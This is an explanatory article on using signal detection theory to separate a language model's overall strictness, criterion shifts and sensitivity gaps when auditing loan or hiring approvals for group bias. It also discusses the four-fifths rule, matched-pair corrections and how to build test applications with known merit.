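# Separating an AI decision-maker's overall strictness from its discrimination between groups

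## What signal detection theory measures in an approval decision

Lenders, employers and public agencies can use a large language model to approve or deny applications. An auditor checking whether the model treats groups fairly will probably look first at its approval rates. Those rates combine the effects of how strict the model is with everyone, whether it holds one group to a higher bar than another, and how well it tells strong applications from weak ones. If the auditor already knows which applications deserve approval, they can use signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, to estimate the three separately.

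Suppose two models each decide 4,000 loan applications, 2,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. In each group, 1,000 applicants are qualified, meaning that the merit standard chosen for the test calls for approval, and 1,000 are unqualified. Both models approve 758 applicants from group A (691 qualified and 67 unqualified) and 659 from group B, so both have an approval gap, the difference between the two groups' approval rates, of about five percentage points. The double-standard model applies a stricter standard to group B, approving 615 qualified applicants and 44 unqualified ones. The poor-reading model is worse at distinguishing qualified from unqualified applicants in group B, and approves 500 qualified and 159 unqualified. An auditor who counts only approvals cannot tell the two models apart.

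### The two curves and the bar

Signal detection theory assumes that a decision-maker reduces each application to one quantity, the strength of the evidence for approving it, and approves whenever that quantity exceeds a threshold. Sometimes both can be observed directly. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder when a child scores 10 or more on a checklist. With a language model, the auditor sees only the decisions and infers the evidence strength and the threshold from them. The theory describes behavior, so it can be useful even if no single number inside the model corresponds to the threshold.

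Qualified applicants produce stronger evidence on average, but a reliable borrower may have a patchy employment record, and an unreliable one may write a polished letter. Plotting how often each level of evidence occurs among qualified and unqualified applicants gives two overlapping bell curves, with the unqualified on the left and the qualified on the right. The threshold cuts through both curves. Approving a qualified applicant is a hit and denying one is a miss, while approving an unqualified applicant is a false alarm and denying one is a correct rejection. Two rates are enough to describe all four outcomes. The hit rate H is the share of qualified applicants approved, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of unqualified applicants approved.

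In Stanislaw and Todorov's illustration, the curves have means of 0 and 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0.5. About 93 percent of the right-hand curve lies above the threshold, which is the hit rate, and about 31 percent of the left-hand curve does, which is the false-alarm rate. Moving the threshold right lowers both rates, and moving it left raises both. Getting more hits and fewer false alarms at the same time requires curves that overlap less.

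The mathematics dates from the 1940s and 1950s, when one of its uses was picking out radar signals from noise. David Green and John Swets set it out for psychologists in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. In 1999, Stanislaw and Todorov reported that more than 2,000 works had cited the book. Their list of applications included personnel selection, where desirable applicants are the signal and undesirable ones are the noise.

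### From two rates to d' and c

The auditor needs the z transform to get from the rates back to the curves. For any share p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) with a share p of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Now put the average of the unqualified curve at 0 and the average of the qualified curve at d', give both a standard deviation of 1, and place the threshold at t. The share of unqualified applicants above t is F, which makes z(F) equal to −t. The share of qualified applicants above t is H, which makes z(H) equal to d' − t. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold and leaves the distance between the curves, the sensitivity:

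d' = z(H) − z(F)

The midpoint between the curves lies at d'/2. The criterion c is the distance from that midpoint to the threshold, t − d'/2, and in terms of the rates this comes to:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

*The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* (Huang and Ferreira, 2020) applies the method to people's judgments of whether a sentence sounds acceptable, but its example numbers work equally well for loans. Suppose a model approves 20 of 25 qualified applicants and 10 of 25 unqualified ones, so H is 0.8 and F is 0.4. Their z-transforms are 0.842 and −0.253, which give a d' of 1.095 and a c of −0.294. The curves for the two groups are therefore a little more than one standard deviation apart, and the approval threshold is about three-tenths of a standard deviation on the lenient side of the midpoint.

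The sign of the criterion c depends on which answer counts as "yes". Here, approval counts as "yes", so a positive c means strict and a negative c means lenient. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) instead treats the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit, so a lower c means a greater tendency to refuse. Comparing criteria across studies therefore requires checking which answer each study counts as "yes".

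Separating strictness from discrimination matters in practice because different problems can produce the same overall score. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models on a benchmark of whether to call an outside software tool. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The models separated the cases about equally well but differed in their criterion, or how readily they called the tool. Stanislaw and Todorov describe something similar in factories, where quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items later in a shift. The usual cause is a change in the inspectors' criterion, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors were losing the ability to see the faults.

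All of this assumes that both curves are normal (the standard bell shape) and have the same spread. Analysts cannot test either assumption from approve-or-deny decisions alone, which is one reason some of them fit extended models.

### Two groups, three quantities

With two groups there are four curves, a qualified and an unqualified one for each, and the auditor calculates d' and c for each group separately. Three quantities follow. General strictness is the average of the criteria that the model applies to the groups. The criterion shift is the criterion for one group minus the criterion for the comparison group. The sensitivity gap is the difference between the groups in d'. With group A as the comparison, the two models from the start of the section come out like this:

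| Decisions | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Approval rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, both models | 0.691 | 0.067 | 37.9% | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Group B, double-standard model | 0.615 | 0.044 | 33.0% | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| Group B, poor-reading model | 0.500 | 0.159 | 33.0% | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The double-standard model has a criterion shift of 0.21 and no sensitivity gap, while the poor-reading model has a sensitivity gap of −1.0 and no criterion shift. General strictness is 0.60 for the double-standard model and 0.50 for the poor-reading model, so a stricter criterion for one group also raises the average.

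Psychologists have made this calculation for human evaluators. In *The Judgment Bias Task*, Axt, Nguyen and Nosek (2018) had participants accept or reject 64 applicants to a hypothetical honor society. Half of the applicants had slightly better grades, letters and interview scores than the rest, and each file included a photograph irrelevant to merit. The researchers computed sensitivity and criterion separately for each social group, with higher criterion values meaning stricter judgment. In later data from the same task, Axt and Johnson (2021), in *Understanding mechanisms behind discrimination using diffusion decision modeling*, report that participants accepted 68 percent of qualified and 34 percent of unqualified applicants. Those averages give a d' of roughly 0.9 and a c very close to zero, as expected when participants are told to accept half of the applicants.

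*Reducing Discrimination* (Axt and Lai, 2019) gives a purer example of a criterion shift, in hiring. A company reviews 25 qualified and 25 unqualified applicants of each sex. It wrongly hires 15 unqualified men and wrongly rejects 5 qualified men, but wrongly hires 5 unqualified women and wrongly rejects 15 qualified women. (The article's printed table does not match these group sizes, so the figures here follow its text.) The hit and false-alarm rates are 0.8 and 0.6 for men, and 0.4 and 0.2 for women. Sensitivity is 0.59 for both. The criterion is −0.55 for men and +0.55 for women, so the company applies a severe double standard, with a criterion shift of about 1.1, even though its general strictness is exactly zero.

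Axt and Lai also describe bias more loosely, as the proportion of errors that favor one group, but this proportion does not always change with the criterion shift. In their example, a better-informed company makes only 4 errors per sex, but three-quarters of the errors about men still favor men, and three-quarters of the errors about women still disfavor women. By the formulas above, the criterion shift falls from 1.1 to about 0.6.

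No published study seems to have estimated all three quantities for a language model's approvals. Dong and colleagues measured sensitivity and criterion in 44 open models, but for decisions about whether to take an action, and they did not compare groups of people. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) did compare groups, by changing the demographic signals in résumés and tracking how the scores and shortlists of four AI models changed. Those résumés had no labels for who was a good fit, and the study did not vary demographic signals in the labeled set it used to check accuracy, partly because of the computation required. Calculating hit and false-alarm rates by group requires both the labels and the demographic signals in the same test. For now, the evidence that the three quantities behave as the theory predicts comes from studies of human evaluators and of other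 kinds of decision.

### What the three quantities leave open

A model can arrive at the same criterion shift in different ways. It might require more evidence from group B, or it might apply one threshold to everyone but mark down every application from group B by the same amount, which moves both of that group's curves to the left. The hit and false-alarm rates are the same in either case, so you can't tell from them which one happened. Axt and Johnson found the same limit with human evaluators. Signal detection theory could not distinguish an initial preference for attractive candidates from the use of attractiveness as evidence of merit, so they turned to a model that also uses response times.

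A gap in sensitivity (d') between groups can have more than one cause. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) estimates thresholds and sensitivities from the error rates of people who label social media posts, and warns that a low d' may mean that the cases are hard or that the labelers are careless. Carelessness toward one group's posts can itself be a form of bias. Matched applications, which are identical except for a sign of group membership such as a name, remove much of the doubt about the cause because they are equally hard to judge for both groups.

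When d' differs between groups, "the same bar" also has more than one meaning. *Fairness On The Ground* compares implied thresholds, meaning the probability that a case exactly at the threshold is a true positive (for loans, that the applicant is qualified). With equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants, its formula reduces to 1/(1 + e^(−c × d')). The implied threshold for group A is 73 percent in both the double-standard and poor-reading models. For group B, it is 80 percent in the double-standard model, which is consistent with the criterion shift, but 62 percent in the poor-reading model. The poor-reading model is thus easier on group B by this measure, even though c is the same for both groups. A criterion shift is therefore hard to interpret unless the sensitivity gap is reported with it.

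The zero point of c also depends on the test. Dong and colleagues point out that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels varies with the mix of examples in the benchmark. Two models that each have a general strictness of 0.5, measured on different sets of loan files, may therefore not be equally strict. Comparisons between groups are safer when both groups submit the same files.

### Why an approval rate cannot recover them

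If a share q of a group's applicants is qualified, the group's approval rate is:

approval rate = q × H + (1 − q) × F

That is one equation with two unknowns, even when the auditor knows q. Group B's 33 percent approval rate fits a d' of 2 with a c of 0.71, or a d' of 1 with a c of 0.50. It also fits a model that ignores the application and approves a random third of everybody, which has a d' of 0 and a c of 0.44. Subtracting one group's approval rate from another's does not help, because the two rates depend on four unknowns.

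With real applicants, q is usually unknown as well and can differ between groups. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) defines discrimination in lending as the use of different thresholds for different groups, and constructs a case in which a uniform 50 percent threshold still produces a lower lending rate for one group. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes two hypothetical situations with identical search rates for drivers and identical rates of successful searches. In one of them, the search threshold is 25 percent for blue drivers and 30 percent for red drivers, which is the opposite of the discrimination that the observed rates suggest.

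### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Research on fair machine learning already compares hit and false-alarm rates between groups. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) define equal opportunity as equal hit rates, meaning that qualified applicants have the same chance of approval whatever their group. Equalized odds, a stronger criterion, also requires equal false-alarm rates. They proposed these criteria partly because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity, the rule that groups should have equal approval rates. A lender can satisfy that rule by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the approval rates match. They note that this can arise naturally where training data on a group is scarce.

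Since d' and c together determine H and F, equalized odds holds exactly when the criterion shift and the sensitivity gap are both zero. Equal opportunity requires only equal hit rates. Because z(H) = d'/2 − c, hit rates match whenever the criterion shift is half the sensitivity gap. The poor-reading model could meet this condition if its criterion for group B were lowered from 0.50 to 0. Its hit rate for group B would rise to 0.691, the same as group A's, but its false-alarm rate would rise to 0.309, compared with 0.067 for group A. The model would then satisfy equal opportunity even though its sensitivity for group B was as low as before.

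The signal detection quantities are calculated from the same two rates, but they separate the decision-maker's threshold from its ability to tell good cases from bad. That separation is only as reliable as the assumption about the shape of the curves. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows why the separation is needed. When groups differ in their underlying distributions of risk, a single threshold applied to everyone will typically still produce unequal error rates, so a failure of equalized odds does not establish a double standard. *Fairness On The Ground* describes a mix of obviously good, obviously bad and truly ambiguous cases, which two bell curves cannot represent, so the estimated threshold will be wrong. An auditor who writes the test applications can at least control that mix and make it the same for both groups.

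## How strictness alone changes the disparity an audit reports

Suppose an auditor runs the same test twice, once with a prompt telling the model to be cautious and once with a prompt telling it to give applicants the benefit of the doubt. The two runs may produce quite different disparities even if the model applies the same double standard in both, because the usual measures of disparity all depend on how many people the model approves overall. The calculation below keeps the double standard fixed and changes only general strictness.

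### One double standard at five levels of strictness

Let half of the applicants in each group be qualified, let sensitivity be 1.5 for both groups, and let the model hold group B to a criterion 0.2 higher than group A's. If general strictness is c, group A faces a criterion of c − 0.1 and group B one of c + 0.1. Write Φ for the reverse of the z transform, so that Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of x. The formulas for d' and c can then be turned around to give the two rates:

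H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

When general strictness is zero, group A's criterion is −0.1. Its hit rate is Φ(0.85), or 80.2 percent, and its false-alarm rate is Φ(−0.65), or 25.8 percent. Half of the applicants are qualified, so the approval rate is the average of the two, 53.0 percent. For group B, the same steps give a hit rate of 74.2 percent, a false-alarm rate of 19.8 percent, and an approval rate of 47.0 percent.

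Besides the approval gap, an audit can compare 53 with 47 using three ratios. The approval ratio is the lower approval rate divided by the higher. The denial ratio, as used here, is group B's denial rate divided by group A's. The odds ratio is group A's odds of approval, meaning approvals per denial, divided by group B's.

| General strictness (c) | Group A approved | Group B approved | Approval gap (points) | Approval ratio | Denial ratio | Odds ratio |
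|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (strict) | 13.7% | 10.4% | 3.3 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| 1.0 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 4.7 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 53.0% | 47.0% | 6.0 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| −1.0 | 80.2% | 75.5% | 4.7 | 0.94 | 1.24 | 1.32 |
| −1.5 (lenient) | 89.6% | 86.3% | 3.3 | 0.96 | 1.32 | 1.37 |

The approval gap is widest at moderate strictness and almost halves at either extreme. The approval ratio rises steadily, from 0.76 for the strictest model to 0.96 for the most lenient. A strict default makes this double standard look smaller in percentage points but worse as a ratio, while a lenient default makes it look small by both measures. The denial ratio shows the opposite trend, with the disparity looking larger as the model becomes more lenient. Approval rates of 90 and 86 percent may reassure an auditor, even though the model turns down group B about a third more often than group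 A. The odds ratio changes least and is the same for a strict model as for an equally lenient one, but it still varies somewhat with strictness.

Human employers are a real example of the strict case. For their 2004 article *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names drew callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45 percent. The callback rates differ by only 3.2 percentage points, but the Black-to-white ratio is 0.67. The same ratio for denial rates is 1.04, so someone who compared only rejections would have seen almost no disparity.

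### Why the figures move

A slightly higher bar for group B changes the outcome only for applicants whose evidence falls between the two bars. The approval gap is the share of applicants in that strip, and the area of a narrow strip is roughly its width times its height:

approval gap ≈ criterion shift × density at the threshold

The density is the height of the pooled curve, which combines qualified and unqualified applicants. With equal numbers of each, it is ½[φ(c − d'/2) + φ(c + d'/2)], where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. At c = 0 both terms are 0.301, so the gap is about 0.2 × 0.301, or 6.0 points. At c = 1.5 the terms are 0.301 and 0.032, which average 0.166, and the gap is about 3.3 points. At c = −1.5 the two terms swap values and the gap is the same. The gap is smaller at either extreme because fewer applicants are close enough to the bar for the double standard to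 affect them.

The approval ratio depends on the gap as a fraction of group A's approval rate. The gap of 3.3 points is about 24 percent of the 13.7 percent approval rate at c = 1.5, but under 4 percent of the 89.6 percent rate at c = −1.5. As the bar moves into the right-hand tail, the share of applicants above it shrinks faster than the share right at it, so the fraction keeps growing. The same reasoning applies to the denial ratio in the left-hand tail.

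When d' exceeds 2, the gap is no longer widest in the middle, because the pooled curve has two humps with a dip between them. With a d' of 3 and the same criterion shift of 0.2, the approval gap is 2.6 points at c = 0 and 4.0 points at c = 1.5 or −1.5. This could easily mislead an auditor whose test applications are all obviously good or obviously bad. A model with a moderate bar would show very little disparity on that test because hardly any applications fall near the bar.

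The gap in hit rates, which equal opportunity compares, also changes with strictness. In the table's example, the model approves 25.8 percent of group A's qualified applicants and 19.8 percent of group B's at c = 1.5, a gap of 6.0 points. At c = −1.5 it approves 99.1 and 98.4 percent, a gap of 0.6 points. The z transform removes the effect of strictness, so z(H) for group A minus z(H) for group B is 0.2 in every row.

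These calculations assume that scores follow bell-shaped curves, but language models' scores can be distributed very differently. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) tested ten open models, now fairly old, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. In the résumé test, each model judged whether candidates fit a job, and the resulting scores determined the candidates' ranking. Every pool had eight candidates, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. When only the top candidate was selected, the average score gap between a group and white men correlated only weakly with the gap in selection rates (0.13). In a second task, grading essays, the correlation was 0.89.

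Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the shape of the scores may explain the difference. The résumé scores were heavily skewed and had extreme outliers, while the essay scores were closer to symmetrical. That fits the strip argument, since the average of such skewed scores is a poor guide to how many candidates are near the cutoff. A measure based on how often the model ranked one group's candidate above the other's did much better on résumés, with a correlation of 0.86.

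Choosing one candidate from eight also fixes the approval rate at 12.5 percent. Whoever sets the quota decides the strictness, and the model's tendency to score everyone high or low has no effect on it. The model's general strictness matters when it approves or denies each application separately.

### When strictness reverses the favored group

So far, group A has had the higher approval rate in every row, and only the size of its advantage has changed. With a sensitivity gap, strictness can also change which group has the higher rate. Suppose the model's d' is 2 for group A and 1 for group B, its c is the same for both, and half of each group is qualified. At c = 1.5 it approves 15.7 percent of group A and 9.1 percent of group B. At c = 0 it approves exactly half of each. At c = −1.5 it approves 84.3 percent of group A and 90.9 percent of group B.

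The AI tells qualified and unqualified applicants apart better in group A, so it rates that group's qualified applicants higher and its unqualified applicants lower, while group B's ratings cluster around the middle. Group A therefore has more applicants at both extremes, so more of its applicants clear a high bar and more fall below a low one.

The poor-reading model from the previous section behaves this way. At its criterion of 0.50, it approved about 38 percent of group A and 33 percent of group B. If its operator loosened the prompt until c was −0.50 for both groups, it would approve about 62 percent of group A and 67 percent of group B. Group A would then have the lower approval rate and might be the next to complain.

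The crossover is at c = 0 only because half of the applicants are qualified. If 30 percent of each group were qualified, the crossover would be at a c of about 0.6, and at c = 0 the model would already favor group B, by 42 percent to 36. Every measure that compares the two approval rates has this problem, because it reverses when the group with the higher rate changes. In the original example, the odds ratio falls from 1.87 at c = 1.5 to 0.53 at c = −1.5.

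### The four-fifths rule

US employment law has a well-known benchmark for the approval ratio. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted jointly by the EEOC (1978), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and three other agencies. The guidelines compare each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. A rate below four-fifths of the highest generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on a race, sex or ethnic group, and a rate above four-fifths generally does not. The guidelines cover hiring, promotion and other employment decisions but not loans or public benefits, though the same ratio can be calculated for those.

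The double standard in the table passes this test at a general strictness (c) of 1.0, where the ratio is 0.81, and fails it at 1.5, where the ratio is 0.76. The ratio falls below 0.8 at a c of about 1.07, when the model approves roughly one applicant in five. For a lenient model with a c of −1.5, the criterion shift could grow from 0.2 to 1.1 and the ratio would still be just above 0.8.

Strictness also makes the ratio noisier. If an unbiased model approves 50 percent of each group on average, and each group has 100 applicants, chance alone will push the ratio below 0.8 in about 11 percent of tests. With an average approval rate of 12 percent, this will happen in roughly half of tests. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) gives reasons for caution in using the four-fifths rule.

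The guidelines partly allow for this. A smaller difference can still be adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's actions have discouraged some groups from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual. Agencies also look first at the whole selection process. If it shows no adverse impact, they will usually leave its individual steps alone, so a language model that screens résumés could have a poor ratio without attracting attention. None of these provisions adjusts for how strict the employer is.

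Adverse impact is also only the first step in a legal case. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the challenger must show that a particular hiring practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The challenger can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is now uncertain. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), which survives in archived copies, discussed how to assess adverse impact in selection tools that use AI and cited the 1978 guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of June 9, concluded that those guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects alone and so push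 employers toward race-based decisions. Its specific objections were to the rules on validating selection procedures and to the separate affirmative action guidelines, and it did not mention the four-fifths rule by name. It accepted that statistics can still serve as evidence of intentional discrimination.

DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported that on June 24 the White House office that reviews regulations extended the guidelines' recordkeeping requirement through June 2029. But according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive guidelines themselves in November 2026, effective January 2027, and to propose ending the recordkeeping requirement separately. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. OPM, which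 oversees federal hiring, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations.

The EEOC clearly intends to drop the four-fifths rule, but no final rule seems to have been issued by early December 2026, so it is probably still formally in place. Removing it would not end disparate-impact claims. According to the National Law Review, these rest on Title VII itself, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring them. Auditors may therefore keep encountering 0.8 as a benchmark for some time, and will need to know how much of a ratio comes from strictness.

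### Scanlan on relative differences

The lawyer James Scanlan has argued for decades that people who study disparities overlook this dependence. In work such as his 2014 article *Race and Mortality Revisited*, he writes that as an outcome becomes rarer, the relative difference between groups in experiencing it tends to grow, while the relative difference in avoiding it tends to shrink. His usual illustration is a test on which two groups' average scores differ by half a standard deviation. If 80 percent of the higher-scoring group passes, about 63 percent of the other group does. Lowering the cutoff until 95 percent of the higher-scoring group passes raises the other group's pass rate to about 87 percent. The ratio of pass rates improves from 0.79 to 0.92, but the ratio of failure rates worsens from about 1.8 to 2.5.

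Scanlan has pressed this point on lending regulators, arguing that they encouraged banks to relax their standards while judging those banks by relative differences in denial rates, which tend to increase when standards are relaxed. The strictness table shows the same effect, even though the double standard is identical at every level of strictness.

He proposes estimating the distance between the underlying curves by taking the difference between the z-transforms of the two rates. An auditor can do this without knowing who is qualified. Applied to the table's overall approval rates, the method gives 0.15 at c = 0, 0.16 at c = 1.0 and 0.17 at c = 1.5, which is much steadier than any of the ratios. The values are below the true shift of 0.2 because the calculation treats each group as a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, whereas the pooled curve of qualified and unqualified applicants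 has a standard deviation of 1.25.

This seems a clear improvement for an auditor who has only approval rates, but it doesn't help with a sensitivity gap. In the example with d' values of 2 and 1, Scanlan's measure goes from 0.33 in group A's favor at c = 1.5 to 0.33 in group B's favor at c = −1.5. His general pattern also fails in this example. Group B's relative disadvantage in denials disappears as denials become rarer, although under the pattern it should grow. Both his pattern and his measure work best when the two groups' curves have about the same spread.

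There is also a case for keeping simpler figures such as the approval gap, which gives the number of extra denials per hundred applicants. An affected group may care about that number most. The same small double standard causes more extra denials when many applicants are near the bar than when few are. But the gap is misleading when used to compare the double standards of two models that differ in strictness.

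### Heckman, Siegelman and Neumark on matched pairs

Economists who study hiring had already worried about unequal spread. In the Urban Institute's audits around 1990, pairs of testers of different races or ethnicities, matched and trained to look equally qualified, applied for the same jobs. In a 1993 chapter criticizing the method, *The Urban Institute Audit Studies*, James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out that the organizers can match only the characteristics they know about. Even if the remaining characteristics are equal on average, they may vary more in one group than in the other, and an employer who applies a single bar to everyone will then select the groups at different rates. Which group is selected more often depends on whether the testers' matched qualifications put them above or below the bar.

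In an audit of a language model, the auditor controls every word the model reads, so a tester's manner or appearance can't affect the result. But the model's judgments could still vary more for one group than for the other. Suppose the model gives qualified applicants an average score of +1 and unqualified ones an average of −1, whatever their group, and approves anyone who scores above 1.5. The standard deviation around those averages is 1 for group A and 2 for group B. The model approves 15.7 percent of group A and 25.3 percent of group B, even though the threshold is the same and group B gets no bonus. With the threshold at −1.5, it approves 84.3 percent of group A and 74.7 percent of group B.

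Here the group with the lower d' gains from strictness, whereas in the earlier example with the same two d' values it lost. The results differ because the earlier example gave both groups the same c, which is measured in units of each group's own spread, while this one gives them the same bar on the model's own scale of scores. Dividing by group B's spread of 2 turns a bar of 1.5 into a c of 0.75, so a signal detection audit would report a criterion shift of −0.75, which looks like leniency toward group B.

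*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) shows how to correct for this when the applications vary in quality. Neumark assumes that better qualifications raise the evaluator's underlying score by the same amount in both groups. Under that assumption, if moving from a weak application to a strong one changes the z-transformed approval rate half as much for group B as for group A, group B's scores must be twice as spread out. He estimates the ratio of the spreads using a probit model, a regression based on the bell curve, and lets the spread differ between groups.

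With just two levels of quality, qualified and unqualified, the ratio of the spreads is simply group A's d' divided by group B's. The penalty on group B, in units of group A's spread, is then:

penalty on group B = (d' for A ÷ d' for B) × c for B − c for A

In the example with erratic scores, the penalty is 2 × 0.75 − 1.5 = 0, which is correct. For the double-standard model from the previous section, whose d' is 2 for both groups, the penalty is 0.21, the same as its criterion shift. For the poor-reading model, the penalty is 2 × 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.50, although that model's criterion shift is zero.

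The last result seems to conflict with the implied thresholds in the previous section, which made the poor-reading model look more lenient toward group B. Those thresholds measure how likely an applicant at the cutoff is to be qualified, whereas Neumark's correction compares the underlying scores and, on his assumption, the model lowers group B's scores. When the sensitivity gap is zero, the correction changes nothing and the criterion shift equals the penalty.

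The correction is valid only if Neumark's assumption holds. A model might score group B's applications as consistently as group A's but give their qualifications only half the weight. This could produce the same hit and false-alarm rates as erratic scoring, but the correction would be wrong. An audit can partly check the assumption by varying several qualifications separately, because extra spread in the scores should weaken the effect of each one by the same proportion.

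The correction can change an audit's conclusions. When Neumark applied it to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés, which did vary in quality, the evidence of discrimination became stronger than the callback gap had suggested. In a 2019 article, *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Judith Rich reexamined ten field experiments that had enough information for the method. The findings on housing held up. In the labor market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Most field experiments published by then could not be rechecked. An audit of a language model will have the same problem if all its applications are equally strong.

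## Building applications whose merit is known

An auditor using a test based on signal detection theory needs both qualified and unqualified applicants in every group, and has to know which are which. The auditor calculates the hit rate from applications that deserve approval and the false-alarm rate from those that do not.

The poor-reading model described earlier shows why an audit needs both qualified and unqualified applicants. It approves 69.1 percent of group A's qualified applicants and 50.0 percent of group B's. An auditor who tests only qualified applicants can see that group B does worse but not why, because a model with a d' of 2 for both groups and a criterion of 1.0 for group B would produce the same two hit rates. To an auditor who tests only unqualified applicants, the model seems to favor group B, because it approves 15.9 percent of them in group B and 6.7 percent in group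 A. Testing both kinds distinguishes the two models, because the one with the higher criterion for group B would approve only 2.3 percent of that group's unqualified applicants.

Few experiments on human employers come close to this, though one by Bertrand and Mullainathan came closer than most. According to Neumark and Rich, Bertrand and Mullainathan generally sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, which differed in experience, employment history and skills. This variation is enough for Neumark's correction, but no rule made the weaker résumés unqualified, so a callback for one does not count as a false alarm.

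### The Judgment Bias Task

The Judgment Bias Task, the honor-society test by Axt and colleagues, is a good template because arithmetic determines which applicants are more qualified. Each of the 64 applications lists science and humanities grade averages (both out of 4), a rating for recommendation letters, and an interview score out of 100. The researchers put everything on a four-point scale, counting letters from 1 for "poor" to 4 for "excellent" and dividing the interview score by 25, and then added the four numbers. An applicant with grades of 3.5 and 3.7, good letters and an interview score of 70 gets 3.5 + 3.7 + 3 + 2.8 = 13. All 32 less qualified applicants total 13, and all 32 more qualified ones total 14. An interview score of 95 would have raised this applicant's total to 14.

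The task tells participants to give the four items equal weight, so a participant who looks only at interviews is breaking the rule, not just disagreeing about merit. The pairing of group signs with applications varies. In the first study, the software paired photographs with applications at random but ensured that half the applications at each qualification level had an attractive face and half an unattractive one. A later version labeled applicants as Democrats or Republicans and used 18 prepared arrangements, across which each application was equally likely to carry either label. It also listed each applicant's number of siblings to make the party label less conspicuous.

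The researchers found criterion shifts in every setting they tried, mostly with little difference in sensitivity:

| Who judged | Favored applicants | c, favored | c, others | d', favored | d', others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Virginia students | More attractive | −0.20 | 0.04 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| University of Virginia students | Own university | −0.14 | 0.01 | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| Democrats | Own party | −0.20 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
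| Republicans | Own party | −0.09 | 0.03 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| White participants (dating profiles) | White | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

In the study in the first row, participants accepted 76 percent of qualified attractive applicants and 70 percent of qualified unattractive ones. Among unqualified applicants, they accepted 37 percent of the attractive and 28 percent of the unattractive. The preference for attractive applicants also appeared among people who said they had treated everyone equally, so asking evaluators whether they are fair is no substitute for testing them. Axt and Lai later used the task to compare ways of reducing discrimination.

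An auditor who gives this task to a language model should change part of its design. The task asks participants to accept about half of the applicants, and the researchers excluded anyone who accepted fewer than 20 percent or more than 80 percent. These rules make sense for studying favoritism, but they would hide a model's general strictness. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a set of hiring, lending and medical triage cases for language models, lets each model choose its own cutoff.

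Researchers can also show a model every application under every group sign. People would notice the repetition, but a model has no record of earlier applications if each one arrives in a separate conversation. This removes a source of noise that Axt and colleagues could only average out, because some combinations of applicant and group sign produced larger criterion shifts than others. They also found that participants weighed the four items unequally. In the political version, the interview score had about four times as much influence as the letters. If one group's qualified applicants had earned their points mostly in interviews and the other's mostly through letters, this unequal weighting alone could have looked like bias.

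However, the arithmetic that makes the labels clear may be a problem. A current language model could probably add up the four numbers and approve every applicant whose total is 14, leaving no errors to analyze. That would be good for an employer who uses such a formula, but an auditor would learn little about how the model judges ordinary résumés. To study that, the auditor can describe the qualifications in prose and keep the scoring rule as an answer key.

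### Where the merit label comes from

Outside a laboratory, the obvious source of a label is a written rule, such as a lender's underwriting policy or the eligibility conditions for a benefit, but many published rules leave some cases unsettled. When Morla and colleagues compared the intended labels of their 48 cases with official criteria, 34 were consistent, 13 were arguable and one was wrong. Most of the problems arose because the criteria set minimum standards and did not decide who should be approved. Five job candidates met the minimum education and experience for their occupation and were borderline only because of their past performance, which no published standard covers. Nine of the twelve loans were not mortgages, so the federal mortgage criteria did not strictly apply. Rules also go out of date, and several loan cases were built around a 43 percent limit on debt relative to income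 that regulators had dropped from the relevant definition in 2021.

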